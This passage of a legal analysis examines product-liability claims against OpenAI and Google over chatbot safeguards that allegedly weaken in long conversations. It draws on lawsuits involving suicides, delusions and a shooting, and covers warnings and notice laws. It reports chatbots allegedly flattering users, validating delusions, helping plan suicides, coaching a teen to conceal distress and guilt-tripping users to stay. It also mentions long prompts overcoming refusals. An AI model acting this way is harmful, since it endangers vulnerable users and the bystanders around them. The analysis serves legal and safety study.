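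The plaintiffs' best comparison is the airbag. The California Court of Appeal noted that courts have applied the test to airbags that failed to open in a serious crash, although few drivers could explain how one works. Drivers do know what an airbag is for, and many users may similarly assume that a chatbot that responded properly to their first mention of suicide will keep doing so, even if they know nothing about context or training.

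Under the consumer-expectations test, it matters how the plaintiff frames the expectation. A judge could easily decide that ordinary people have no view on whether safeguards should stay equally reliable in conversations of any length, because that sounds technical. The expectation that a chatbot won't encourage a suicidal child sounds like a minimum that everyone shares. According to Advocate, the Raines argue along these lines, saying that a reasonable consumer would not expect an AI to cultivate intimacy with a minor or help him plan his suicide. But under that expectation, it makes no difference whether the safeguard weakened or was poor from the start. The test may therefore be most useful to plaintiffs who leave safety degradation out of this argument.

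Users' expectations can also fall as they learn, partly from OpenAI's own statement, that chatbots become unreliable in long conversations. It will then be harder to say that they expected otherwise. In *Barker*, the court refused to excuse the manufacturer of a dangerous product because the public had low expectations of it, which is one reason California kept a second test. Under that test, a user in 2026 who knew about the weakness could still argue that OpenAI should have refreshed the context or checked the replies.

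## Foreseeability, misuse and cause

A developer's knowledge of a risk matters less in a design claim than in most of the claims brought alongside it. Neither of California's design tests requires proof that the developer knew. The 1998 Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, but a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company has noticed it. A developer that never tested a long conversation therefore can't use its ignorance as a defense.

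Negligence and failure-to-warn claims depend on what the developer knew or should have known, and California courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. A published experiment on long contexts can therefore count against OpenAI even if none of its staff read it.

Punitive damages require much more than proof of negligence. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A worried email between two junior engineers might help to prove negligence, but it would add little to a claim for punitive damages unless it reached someone at that level.

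### A dated record of knowledge

The table compares the main evidence of what developers knew with the dates of the injuries. Some entries are only allegations, including one from *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit by the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University.

| Period | Evidence of knowledge | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft caps Bing conversations because long sessions can confuse the model, which came from OpenAI | |
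| 2024 | Anthropic publishes experiments in which very long prompts overcome refusals; OpenAI allegedly receives internal warnings that GPT-4o is sycophantic and manipulative | |
| December 2024 to mid-April 2025 | OpenAI's software allegedly flags 377 of Adam Raine's messages | Michael Lines's suicide attempt; Adam Raine's death; the Florida State University shooting |
| Late April and May 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update as too sycophantic and explains what went wrong | Allan Brooks's delusion |
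| June to 25 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5 system card, from which the Raines infer that it had tested GPT-4o with single messages | The deaths of Alice Carrier, Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI reports large improvements (October) | Jonathan Gavalas's death; the crisis of a 13-year-old Gemini user known as Emma; Mathias Habib's death |

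Nothing public from before Adam Raine's death shows that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened for suicidal users. Microsoft's remark comes closest because it concerned an OpenAI model in ordinary use, but the problem it described was insults and declarations of love. Anthropic's research concerned deliberate attacks. A jury could still find that an expert who knew of both should have tested what happens when a distressed person talks to a chatbot for hours. That finding would be enough for negligence but not for punitive damages.

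The flags on Adam Raine's messages are more direct evidence, because they concerned a particular person while he was alive. OpenAI could reply that no employee saw them. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, but it is unclear whether they would treat a program's output the same way. Plaintiffs could more easily argue that OpenAI should have known, since the flags were on its own computers.

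Joshi's allegation about internal warnings in 2024 would matter a great deal if she could prove it, but she doesn't identify who gave the warnings or quote a document. She also quotes OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic update, in which it admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off" and that launching it anyway was "the wrong call". OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, after Adam Raine's death and the shooting, so neither Raine nor the gunman could have used it beforehand. The explanation is more useful to Brooks, because OpenAI published it in early May, shortly before or around the start of his delusion, and acknowledged in it that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

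The August 2025 statement came after five of the deaths in these cases, including that of Joshi's husband. Since OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, the plaintiffs should ask for the first test result, user complaint or email that described it. If the earliest such record is from June 2025, it would help the estates of Adams and Soelberg but not the Raines.

### Executive knowledge in *Emma v. Google*

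The plaintiffs in *Emma v. Google* make a bolder claim about knowledge by naming the executives who allegedly had it. Emma, a pseudonym for a girl from North Carolina, began using AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google's search engine, heavily on her school laptop in December 2025. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her lawyers' page on the case, alleges that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini, the model behind AI Mode. Gemini allegedly convinced her that she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document, and her father intervened in time.

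The lawyers allege that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and co-founder Sergey Brin knew Gemini 3 Flash was the company's most dangerous model yet but rushed to release it that December to gain ground on competitors. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

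If Pichai and Brin did know, Emma could meet the requirement for punitive damages that someone senior was involved. The evidence described so far, which comes mainly from the non-profit research initiative KORA, doesn't establish that they knew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint cites KORA's findings that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. Outside researchers normally test a model after its release, so these scores may show that the model was dangerous without showing what Google knew at launch. Emma's lawyers will need Google's own test results and whatever its staff told the two executives.

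The phrase "most dangerous yet" may help the design claim more, because it implies that Google already had a safer alternative in the previous model and could have kept it in AI Mode. However, the 7% score makes it harder to argue that weakening caused the harm, since a model that fails a teenager 93% of the time has little reliability left to lose over a long conversation.

There is little evidence of what Google knew earlier. Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* cites as a warning sign a November 2024 incident in which Gemini insulted a student, nearly a year before Jonathan Gavalas died. One hostile message is poor evidence that Google knew its chatbot could sustain a delusion for two months. OpenAI's August 2025 statement is probably a better warning, because anyone at Google could have read it before Gemini 3 Flash came out.

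### Statements and later fixes in court

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) and section 1220 of California's Evidence Code let an opponent use a party's own statements against it. The Raines can therefore show a jury OpenAI's post as evidence that safeguards weaken, though OpenAI can still explain the post or argue that it was wrong.

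The exception works only against the party that made the statement. OpenAI can't use it to prove from its own posts that later versions of ChatGPT were safer. It would probably need a witness whom the plaintiffs could question about the tests. Emma can't use the exception to prove from OpenAI's post that Gemini's safeguards weaken, because Google didn't write the post. She could still offer the post to show that Google had been warned, since even an inaccurate warning can put a company on notice.

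Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of fixes made after an injury as proof of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, but only if the fixes would have made the injury less likely. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it.

Defendants can sometimes keep out evidence of later safety improvements by not disputing that they were feasible. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had not disputed feasibility by arguing that the safety features were not worth their drawbacks. OpenAI could take the same approach in federal court. Arguing that nobody could have made safeguards last longer in 2025 would invite evidence of its October improvements, but arguing only that ending conversations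 would have done more harm than good might keep that evidence out.

California's rule is narrower because section 1151 of the Evidence Code excludes later safety measures only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and doesn't mention defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change because strict liability requires neither negligence nor culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a product unrepaired to keep evidence out of one trial, since that would risk many more injuries and lawsuits. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

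The Raines are suing in state court for both strict liability and negligence. The judge could admit evidence of OpenAI's October 2025 improvements on the strict liability claim and tell jurors to ignore it on the negligence claim, though they may find that hard to do.

The choice of court already matters in Emma's case. She sued in Santa Clara County, but Google moved the case to federal court, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. In the same week, Google announced that it would turn Gemini off by default for school accounts. Rule 407 would normally bar using that change as evidence of a defect. But BNN Bloomberg reports that the change did not cover the AI tools in search, which Emma used. Because the change would not have protected her, it falls outside the rule, but it is also weak evidence that her version of the product was defective.

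Neither rule excludes evidence of a measure taken before the injury. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his family could use the October 2025 improvements as evidence in either court, although OpenAI might also want the jury to hear about them. The August 2025 statement is probably admissible in all these cases, because it describes a weakness rather than fixing it. OpenAI has a better argument for excluding the parts of the post that set out its plans for improvement.

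### Foreseeable misuse

OpenAI lists misuse among the possible causes of Adam Raine's death. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, which the manufacturer must prove. A carmaker, for example, has to expect collisions even though they aren't an intended use of a car.

By that standard, OpenAI's terms of service may hurt its case. They forbid people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, so OpenAI evidently foresaw that some would try. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, which would make little sense if such use were extraordinary. Long conversations are even harder to call misuse, because ChatGPT allows them.

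Deliberate deception by the user is a better basis for the defence. If someone gets a harmful answer in the first minute by lying about why they want it, weakening over long use did not cause it. But lying and weakening can also work together. If ChatGPT rejects a cover story in January and accepts the same story in March, after two months of conversation, only the safeguard has changed, and a jury could reasonably find that the weakening contributed.

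Google may face this issue in Emma's case, since it says AI Mode has protections against attempts to get around its safeguards. One of her lawyers told AFP that she "was able to keep going back over and over and over again". Going back repeatedly involves no trickery, and a developer should expect it from an unhappy 13-year-old.

### Suicide as a break in the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between earlier negligence and the death. The rule has exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court considered claims that the defendants had driven a man to suicide by threatening and humiliating him. It held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The court limited liability for negligence to cases where it caused a mental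 condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse.

The distinction is a problem for plaintiffs because few could prove that OpenAI meant to distress anyone. Those who can't would need psychiatric evidence that ChatGPT caused a loss of control. A jury may think a user who made plans over several weeks was still making choices, although careful planning doesn't rule out severe mental illness.

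Plaintiffs can also rely on the rule that an intervening act usually doesn't protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that very act. For example, a hospital that negligently leaves a suicidal patient alone can't escape liability by arguing that the patient's suicide attempt was an intervening act. A crisis safeguard has the same purpose as the hospital's supervision, so a developer can't easily call the result unforeseeable when the safeguard fails.

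In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT, as a general-purpose chatbot, is unlike a hospital and owes its users no more than a pastor does. The ruling would help OpenAI against a complaint that ChatGPT failed to mention a crisis line, but much less against evidence that its replies made someone worse.

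The plaintiff must also prove that the defect contributed to the death. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case, and cites California's substantial-factor test from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat a claim unless the jury concludes that the person would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT.

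### Shared fault and AB 316

California juries can divide responsibility for an injury among everyone who contributed to it. In *Daly v. General Motors*, the court extended this practice to strict liability and stated that manufacturers are not insurers of their users' safety.

Suppose a jury awards $10 million, of which $2 million is for financial losses and $8 million is for grief and similar harm. It assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the user and 20% to a school. The user's share reduces the award for financial losses to $1.6 million, and the plaintiff can collect all of that from the developer. The developer pays only its own 60% of the award for grief and similar harm, or $4.8 million, which brings its total to $6.4 million.

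Emma's case shows how a third party's mistakes may affect liability. Her lawyers say the monitoring software was misconfigured and that its alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. Google could argue that the school shares the blame, but it would have more trouble blaming Emma, because courts judge children by what is reasonable at their age. Her school had also blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, and she came across AI Mode in an ordinary search.

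A developer can't assign a share of the fault to its own model. AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't defend against a claim by arguing that ChatGPT, rather than an employee, generated the words.

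AB 316 explicitly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular reply, or that the reply did not cause the harm. Courts may find it hard to separate permitted arguments from forbidden ones, because "no one could have predicted what the model would do" is close to the defence the statute bars, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute also doesn't make a product defective or create a new duty.

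The law may not apply to deaths in 2025, because California courts presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct. But plaintiffs could argue that the law only controls what a defendant may say at a trial held after January 2026. The question may not matter much, since even before the law a manufacturer was unlikely to escape liability by blaming its own product.

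### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. Adams had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. ChatGPT had reportedly told Soelberg that his risk of delusion was "near zero", and when he showed it a receipt from a Chinese restaurant, it claimed to find symbols connected with his mother and a demon.

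The estates of Soelberg and his mother, Adams, face different problems. Police reports of Soelberg's alcohol problems and suicide threats go back to 2018, so OpenAI can argue that he was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. It can't argue that his mother shared fault. California has allowed bystanders to claim under strict liability since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), where the court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. But Soelberg's crime came between the chatbot and Adams's death, so her estate has to show that violence of this kind was foreseeable.

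Soelberg's estate tries to include that danger in the consumer-expectations test. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes the estate's argument that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to put "identified individuals" at risk by validating a delusion. The word "identified" matters because in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to take steps to protect that person. If a court extended a similar duty to chatbots, Adams would be a fairly clear case, because her son named her repeatedly.

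The Florida State University case involves no such named victim. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people there, including Tiru Chabba, and wounded several others. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, in federal court in Florida in May 2026. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August.

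In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months about his loneliness, depression, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He asked repeatedly about suicide, but ChatGPT referred him to a hotline only twice. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, and ChatGPT answered without passing the conversation to a human reviewer. Joshi argues that anyone who had read the chats together would have recognised the danger, but ChatGPT never "connected the dots".

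Joshi complains that ChatGPT treated each question separately, although it remembered enough to mention that Ikner had recently become a Christian. She does not claim that its safeguards weakened. She proposes, among other safeguards, a persistent memory that would recognise patterns of risk, while the Raines list memory among ChatGPT's dangerous features. Both could be right, since a memory can build intimacy without supporting safety, but OpenAI will no doubt point out that plaintiffs are asking for opposite designs.

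Much of Joshi's evidence of OpenAI's knowledge is irrelevant. She cites complaints about rushed testing of two models, but OpenAI released them the day before the shooting, so they can't explain the months of earlier chats. She also told reporters that OpenAI "knew this would happen", according to Fortune (2026). A company spokesperson denied wrongdoing.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The motion still appears to be pending.

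OpenAI has a good argument on the duty to warn. A Florida appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), even for a psychiatrist, and Ikner's chats, as Joshi describes them, contain no named target. The argument is less effective against her claim that ChatGPT helped him plan. Florida courts recognise a duty of care when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and that duty doesn't depend on whether the company knew about one person's plan. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT gave him information he could easily have found elsewhere.

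### Early and late replies

This law does not establish whether weakening or some other fault caused a particular injury. The chat log is a simple place to start. If the harmful reply came early in a conversation, weakening over time did not cause it. If it came late, the next question is whether the same model would have given it in a fresh conversation.

An expert can find out by rerunning the user's message with and without the long history. Let *q* be the share of harmful replies in a fresh conversation and *p* the share after the long one. The chance that a fresh conversation would have avoided a given harmful reply is then at least

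(*p* − *q*) / *p*

If *q* is 2% and *p* is 20%, the result is 90%, so the long history was very probably responsible. If *q* is 15% instead, the result is 25%, and the model might well have given the same reply without the long history.

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the alleged cause is more likely than not. The result exceeds 50% when *p* is more than twice *q*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, the Ninth Circuit likewise required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. A chatbot is easier to test this way than a drug because an expert can rerun the same conversation thousands of times. But the expert needs the exact model, system prompt and saved memories, so plaintiffs should ask the court early to order the developer to preserve them.

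To make the comparison fair, the expert should also add a short, accurate summary of what the user had disclosed to the fresh conversation. "I'm ready now" is alarming from someone who has discussed suicide for weeks, but it means almost nothing in an empty chat. If the model responds well with the summary but badly with the full history, the accumulated text probably weakened the safeguard. If it responds badly with both, the safeguard was poor from the start.

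Ayanian describes a case in which the test could be useful. At about 4 a.m. on the day he died, Zane Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly replied with an approving farewell. His message was explicit enough to understand with little context. If GPT-4o would have responded to the same message in a new chat by referring him to a crisis line, his parents would have strong evidence that its safeguards had weakened.

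The Florida State University case would probably fail the test. Joshi alleges that Ikner asked when the student union was busiest. That question is harmless in a fresh conversation, and almost any model would answer it. If ChatGPT was at fault, it was because it made too little use of the earlier chats, so a fresh start would not have helped.

Harm that builds up over hundreds of replies is harder to assess. Suppose a log contains 200 late replies that encouraged a delusion, and tests suggest that a model without the long history would have given only 40 such replies. Weakening then accounts for about 160 of them. The jury still has to decide whether the user would have come to harm from 40 such replies alone, which can't be determined by experiments on the model.

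Late failures may also do more damage than early ones. Restrepo and colleagues argue that lawyers who rely on AI to draft briefs check less carefully after a run of correct analysis, just before the AI invents a case. Their evidence is a simplified model of a different problem, but the reasoning applies to Alice Carrier. ChatGPT had encouraged her to seek help long before it agreed with her fears about crisis lines.

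## Whether a warning would be enough

Warning users on screen that a safeguard weakens with long use costs a developer almost nothing and doesn't depend on any progress in safety training. The developer could then argue that adults who kept chatting had made an informed choice.

Under section 2(c) of the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". A failure-to-warn claim is separate from a design claim, so a plaintiff can lose one and win the other. An adequate warning defeats the failure-to-warn claim but usually not the design claim.

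### Warnings and safer designs

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows why a warning may not be enough. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. Goodrich had warned against this mismatch on a prominent label, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. He did not challenge the label, but argued that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. His expert testified that competitors had used such wire for years. Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making his tyre.

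Goodrich relied on a comment in an older Restatement that let a seller assume people would read and follow a warning. The court rejected that approach and followed comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, which requires a maker that can reasonably adopt a safer design to do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow it. The dissenting justices would have treated Goodrich's label as enough, and pointed out that few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. The majority left the jury to weigh that evidence against the rest.

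California courts take a similar view. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), an appeal court described an adequate warning as "but one factor" in a design claim, according to a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service.

Under the part of comment l that helps developers, adequate warnings will normally make a product reasonably safe if no safer design is reasonably possible. A developer could therefore argue that in 2025 nobody knew how to contain the weakness, but it would still have to show that it had warned people.

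### What developers told users

ChatGPT carries a general notice that it "can make mistakes". The Oxford Uehiro practical ethics blog questions whether this is enough to protect people who treat a chatbot as if it were human. The notice is too vague for a claim about weakening safeguards, because "mistakes" suggests wrong dates and bad arithmetic, not that a chatbot might respond well to a suicidal user at first and badly a month later.

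OpenAI's terms of use restrict the user's conduct, but a warning has to describe the product's dangers. People also accept the terms when they sign up, perhaps months before a conversation becomes dangerous.

A company can undo its own warning through its product's behaviour or its marketing. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999, while a small but blunt disclaimer at the bottom told users to "treat everything it says as fiction". In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court upheld a drug company's liability even though its antibiotic carried warnings, because the company's heavy promotion had led doctors to disregard them. A chatbot that keeps reassuring its user could just as effectively lead them to disregard a warning banner above the conversation.

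OpenAI added break reminders on 4 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). This was after the deaths of Adam Raine and Alice Carrier, and one day before Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Adds Break Reminders and Safer Mental Health Responses* quotes the wording: "You've been chatting a while. Is this a good time for a break?" Users could ignore the reminder and continue. It resembles the prompts on video streaming services and gives no reason for stopping, so a user would not guess from it that the safeguards were weakening.

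Only OpenAI's blog post of 26 August 2025 told the public that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The passage is well down the page, in a section on shortcomings the company was working to fix. The post mentions break reminders in a different section but doesn't connect them with the weakness, and it doesn't advise users to do anything differently in a long conversation. A parent who followed the news might have learned of the problem, but someone four months into nightly conversations with ChatGPT probably would not have looked for the company's blog.

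Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, expect some developers to argue that consumers are responsible for educating themselves. That would be a poor defence here, because users could not see the developer's test results.

### Drafting a better warning

Henderson and Twerski, the two law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, want plaintiffs in warning cases to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning", a proposal that Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, discusses. It is a useful exercise even where courts don't require it. A plaintiff might propose this:

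> This conversation is now very long. ChatGPT's safety protections are less reliable in long conversations, and it may agree with things it should question. If you are thinking about suicide, or if something you've learned here is frightening or hard to believe, please talk to someone you trust before going on. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time.

The warning's content is reasonably good, because it describes the weakness, how it might appear and what to do. It doesn't give the number of messages after which safeguards weaken, because OpenAI has not published one. It doesn't recommend starting a new chat, because that could lose earlier signs of danger. But anyone who wants a harmful answer could learn from the warning that persistence may work, although OpenAI's post had already made that public.

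A warning is also hard to time. Users can easily forget one shown at sign-up, and one shown at the three-hundredth message may come after they have learned to trust the chatbot more than other people. If it appears every hour, they will soon dismiss it without reading. The best time is probably the point in a conversation where tests show that reliability starts to fall, with a repeat if the user brings up suicide or a possible delusion. OpenAI's safety summaries, which record earlier signs of danger and existed by May 2026, could help with this. OpenAI reported that they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations.

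Ordinary software should display the warning in the conversation window, because a warning written by the model would depend on the same training whose effect weakens in long use. Even with a fixed banner, the user can ask ChatGPT about the warning, and a sycophantic model might reply that this conversation is an exception.

A warning to users cannot protect bystanders such as Suzanne Adams, who had no conversation in which to read one. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the public, but it is hard to think of a public warning that would have protected him.

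### Experiments with notices

Two large experiments in 2026 found that telling people they are talking to an AI has no noticeable effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. During the eight-turn chat, some participants saw no banner and others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

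The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger banners lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and made them slightly less inclined to use it again. But people who saw those banners were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw none, and no more willing to repair the conflict. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the strongest banner could have reduced people's conviction that they were right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations.

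Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a notice that halved a chatbot's effect on opinions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Other participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them, and their opinions moved by 6.3 points. The label probably failed because it wasn't news to participants; at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

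The draft warning above would at least tell most users something new. But the chatbot in the British experiment argued for a policy on a campaign's behalf, while the chatbots in many of the lawsuits allegedly agreed with what users already believed or felt, which is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Users may find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that is trying to persuade them.

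*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. A browser extension sent each reply to a second model, which looked for problems such as overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results in the first week and displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behaviour changed much less. They challenged, checked or asked for sources after 8.7% of the flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

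Warnings can also make people less careful. In the second week, participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often, and one felt more comfortable trusting replies that had no flag. The tool flagged 44% of replies that week, which is a lot for anyone to take seriously. Users rated 80% of the flags about relying on health or legal advice as helpful, but only 42% of those about a chatbot presenting itself as human. The study had no separate control group, and only one of its more than 1,000 conversations was mainly about mental health, so it is weak evidence about people in crisis.

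There seems to be no published trial of break reminders in chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Many of the teenagers whose posts it analysed wanted to cut down, and it draws on research into social media to recommend casual, non-judgmental nudges over blunt notices. But a reminder may achieve little if the chatbot then pressures the user to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation such as guilt appeals. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

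Reminders might even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague. They argue that repeatedly reminding isolated people that a chatbot isn't human could deepen their distress. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, none of the banners made people feel significantly less understood or cared for, though the researchers did not select participants for loneliness.

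### Minors, people in crisis and people with delusions

A warning works only if the user wants to avoid the danger and is able to act. When the user is a child, the person able to act is often a parent. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, notes that a maker of children's products can be liable for failing to give parents the information they need to assess the risk and intervene. A banner in a teenager's private chat doesn't give parents that information. The developer would need to warn parents when they set up the child's account or link it to their own, and even then the warning wouldn't reach parents who didn't know the account existed.

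Suicidal users are a more basic problem, because a warning that a product might kill them relies on their wish to stay alive, which may be weak or absent when the warning appears. To address this, the draft suggests a person to contact, but ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine the same kind of referral more than 100 times. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* adds that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis.

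A notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't contradict most of the delusions in these cases. Jonathan Gavalas's alleged delusion was about an AI "wife", so a reminder that Gemini was an AI would have confirmed part of the story. A different warning might have helped Allan Brooks, who says he kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check. He was already looking for a reason to doubt it, and a message from outside the model that it tends to agree too readily in long conversations would have given him one.

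A developer that relied on a warning alone would leave some of its most vulnerable users with much of the original risk. Under comment l, makers should avoid this when a safer design is reasonably available.

### California's and New York's required notices

Lawmakers have nevertheless relied partly on notices. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports that California and New York want companies to remind users that chatbots aren't real. California's law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. New York's law covers AI companions designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT probably meets California's definition because of its memory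 and conversational manner. Whether New York's law covers it is less clear, because that law depends more on what the system is designed to do.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder at least every three hours | For all users, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
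| Break reminder | For known minors, at least every three hours | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

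California also requires a general notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies give the AI notice even if they think most people don't need it. New York requires the AI notice for every user, although it had no detectable effect in either of the large experiments.

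Neither law requires a developer to tell users that safeguards weaken. California's three-hour reminder comes closest, because it appears during long use, but it doesn't have to explain why a break might matter. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that this and the other extra duties for minors apply only when the operator "knows" a user's age. If the law had been in force in March 2025, when Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, he might have received one reminder on a typical day. That assumes he chatted without a long pause and that a record of his age in ChatGPT's memory counted as OpenAI's knowledge. Brooks, Carrier and Lines were adults, so the law would not have required any break reminders for them.

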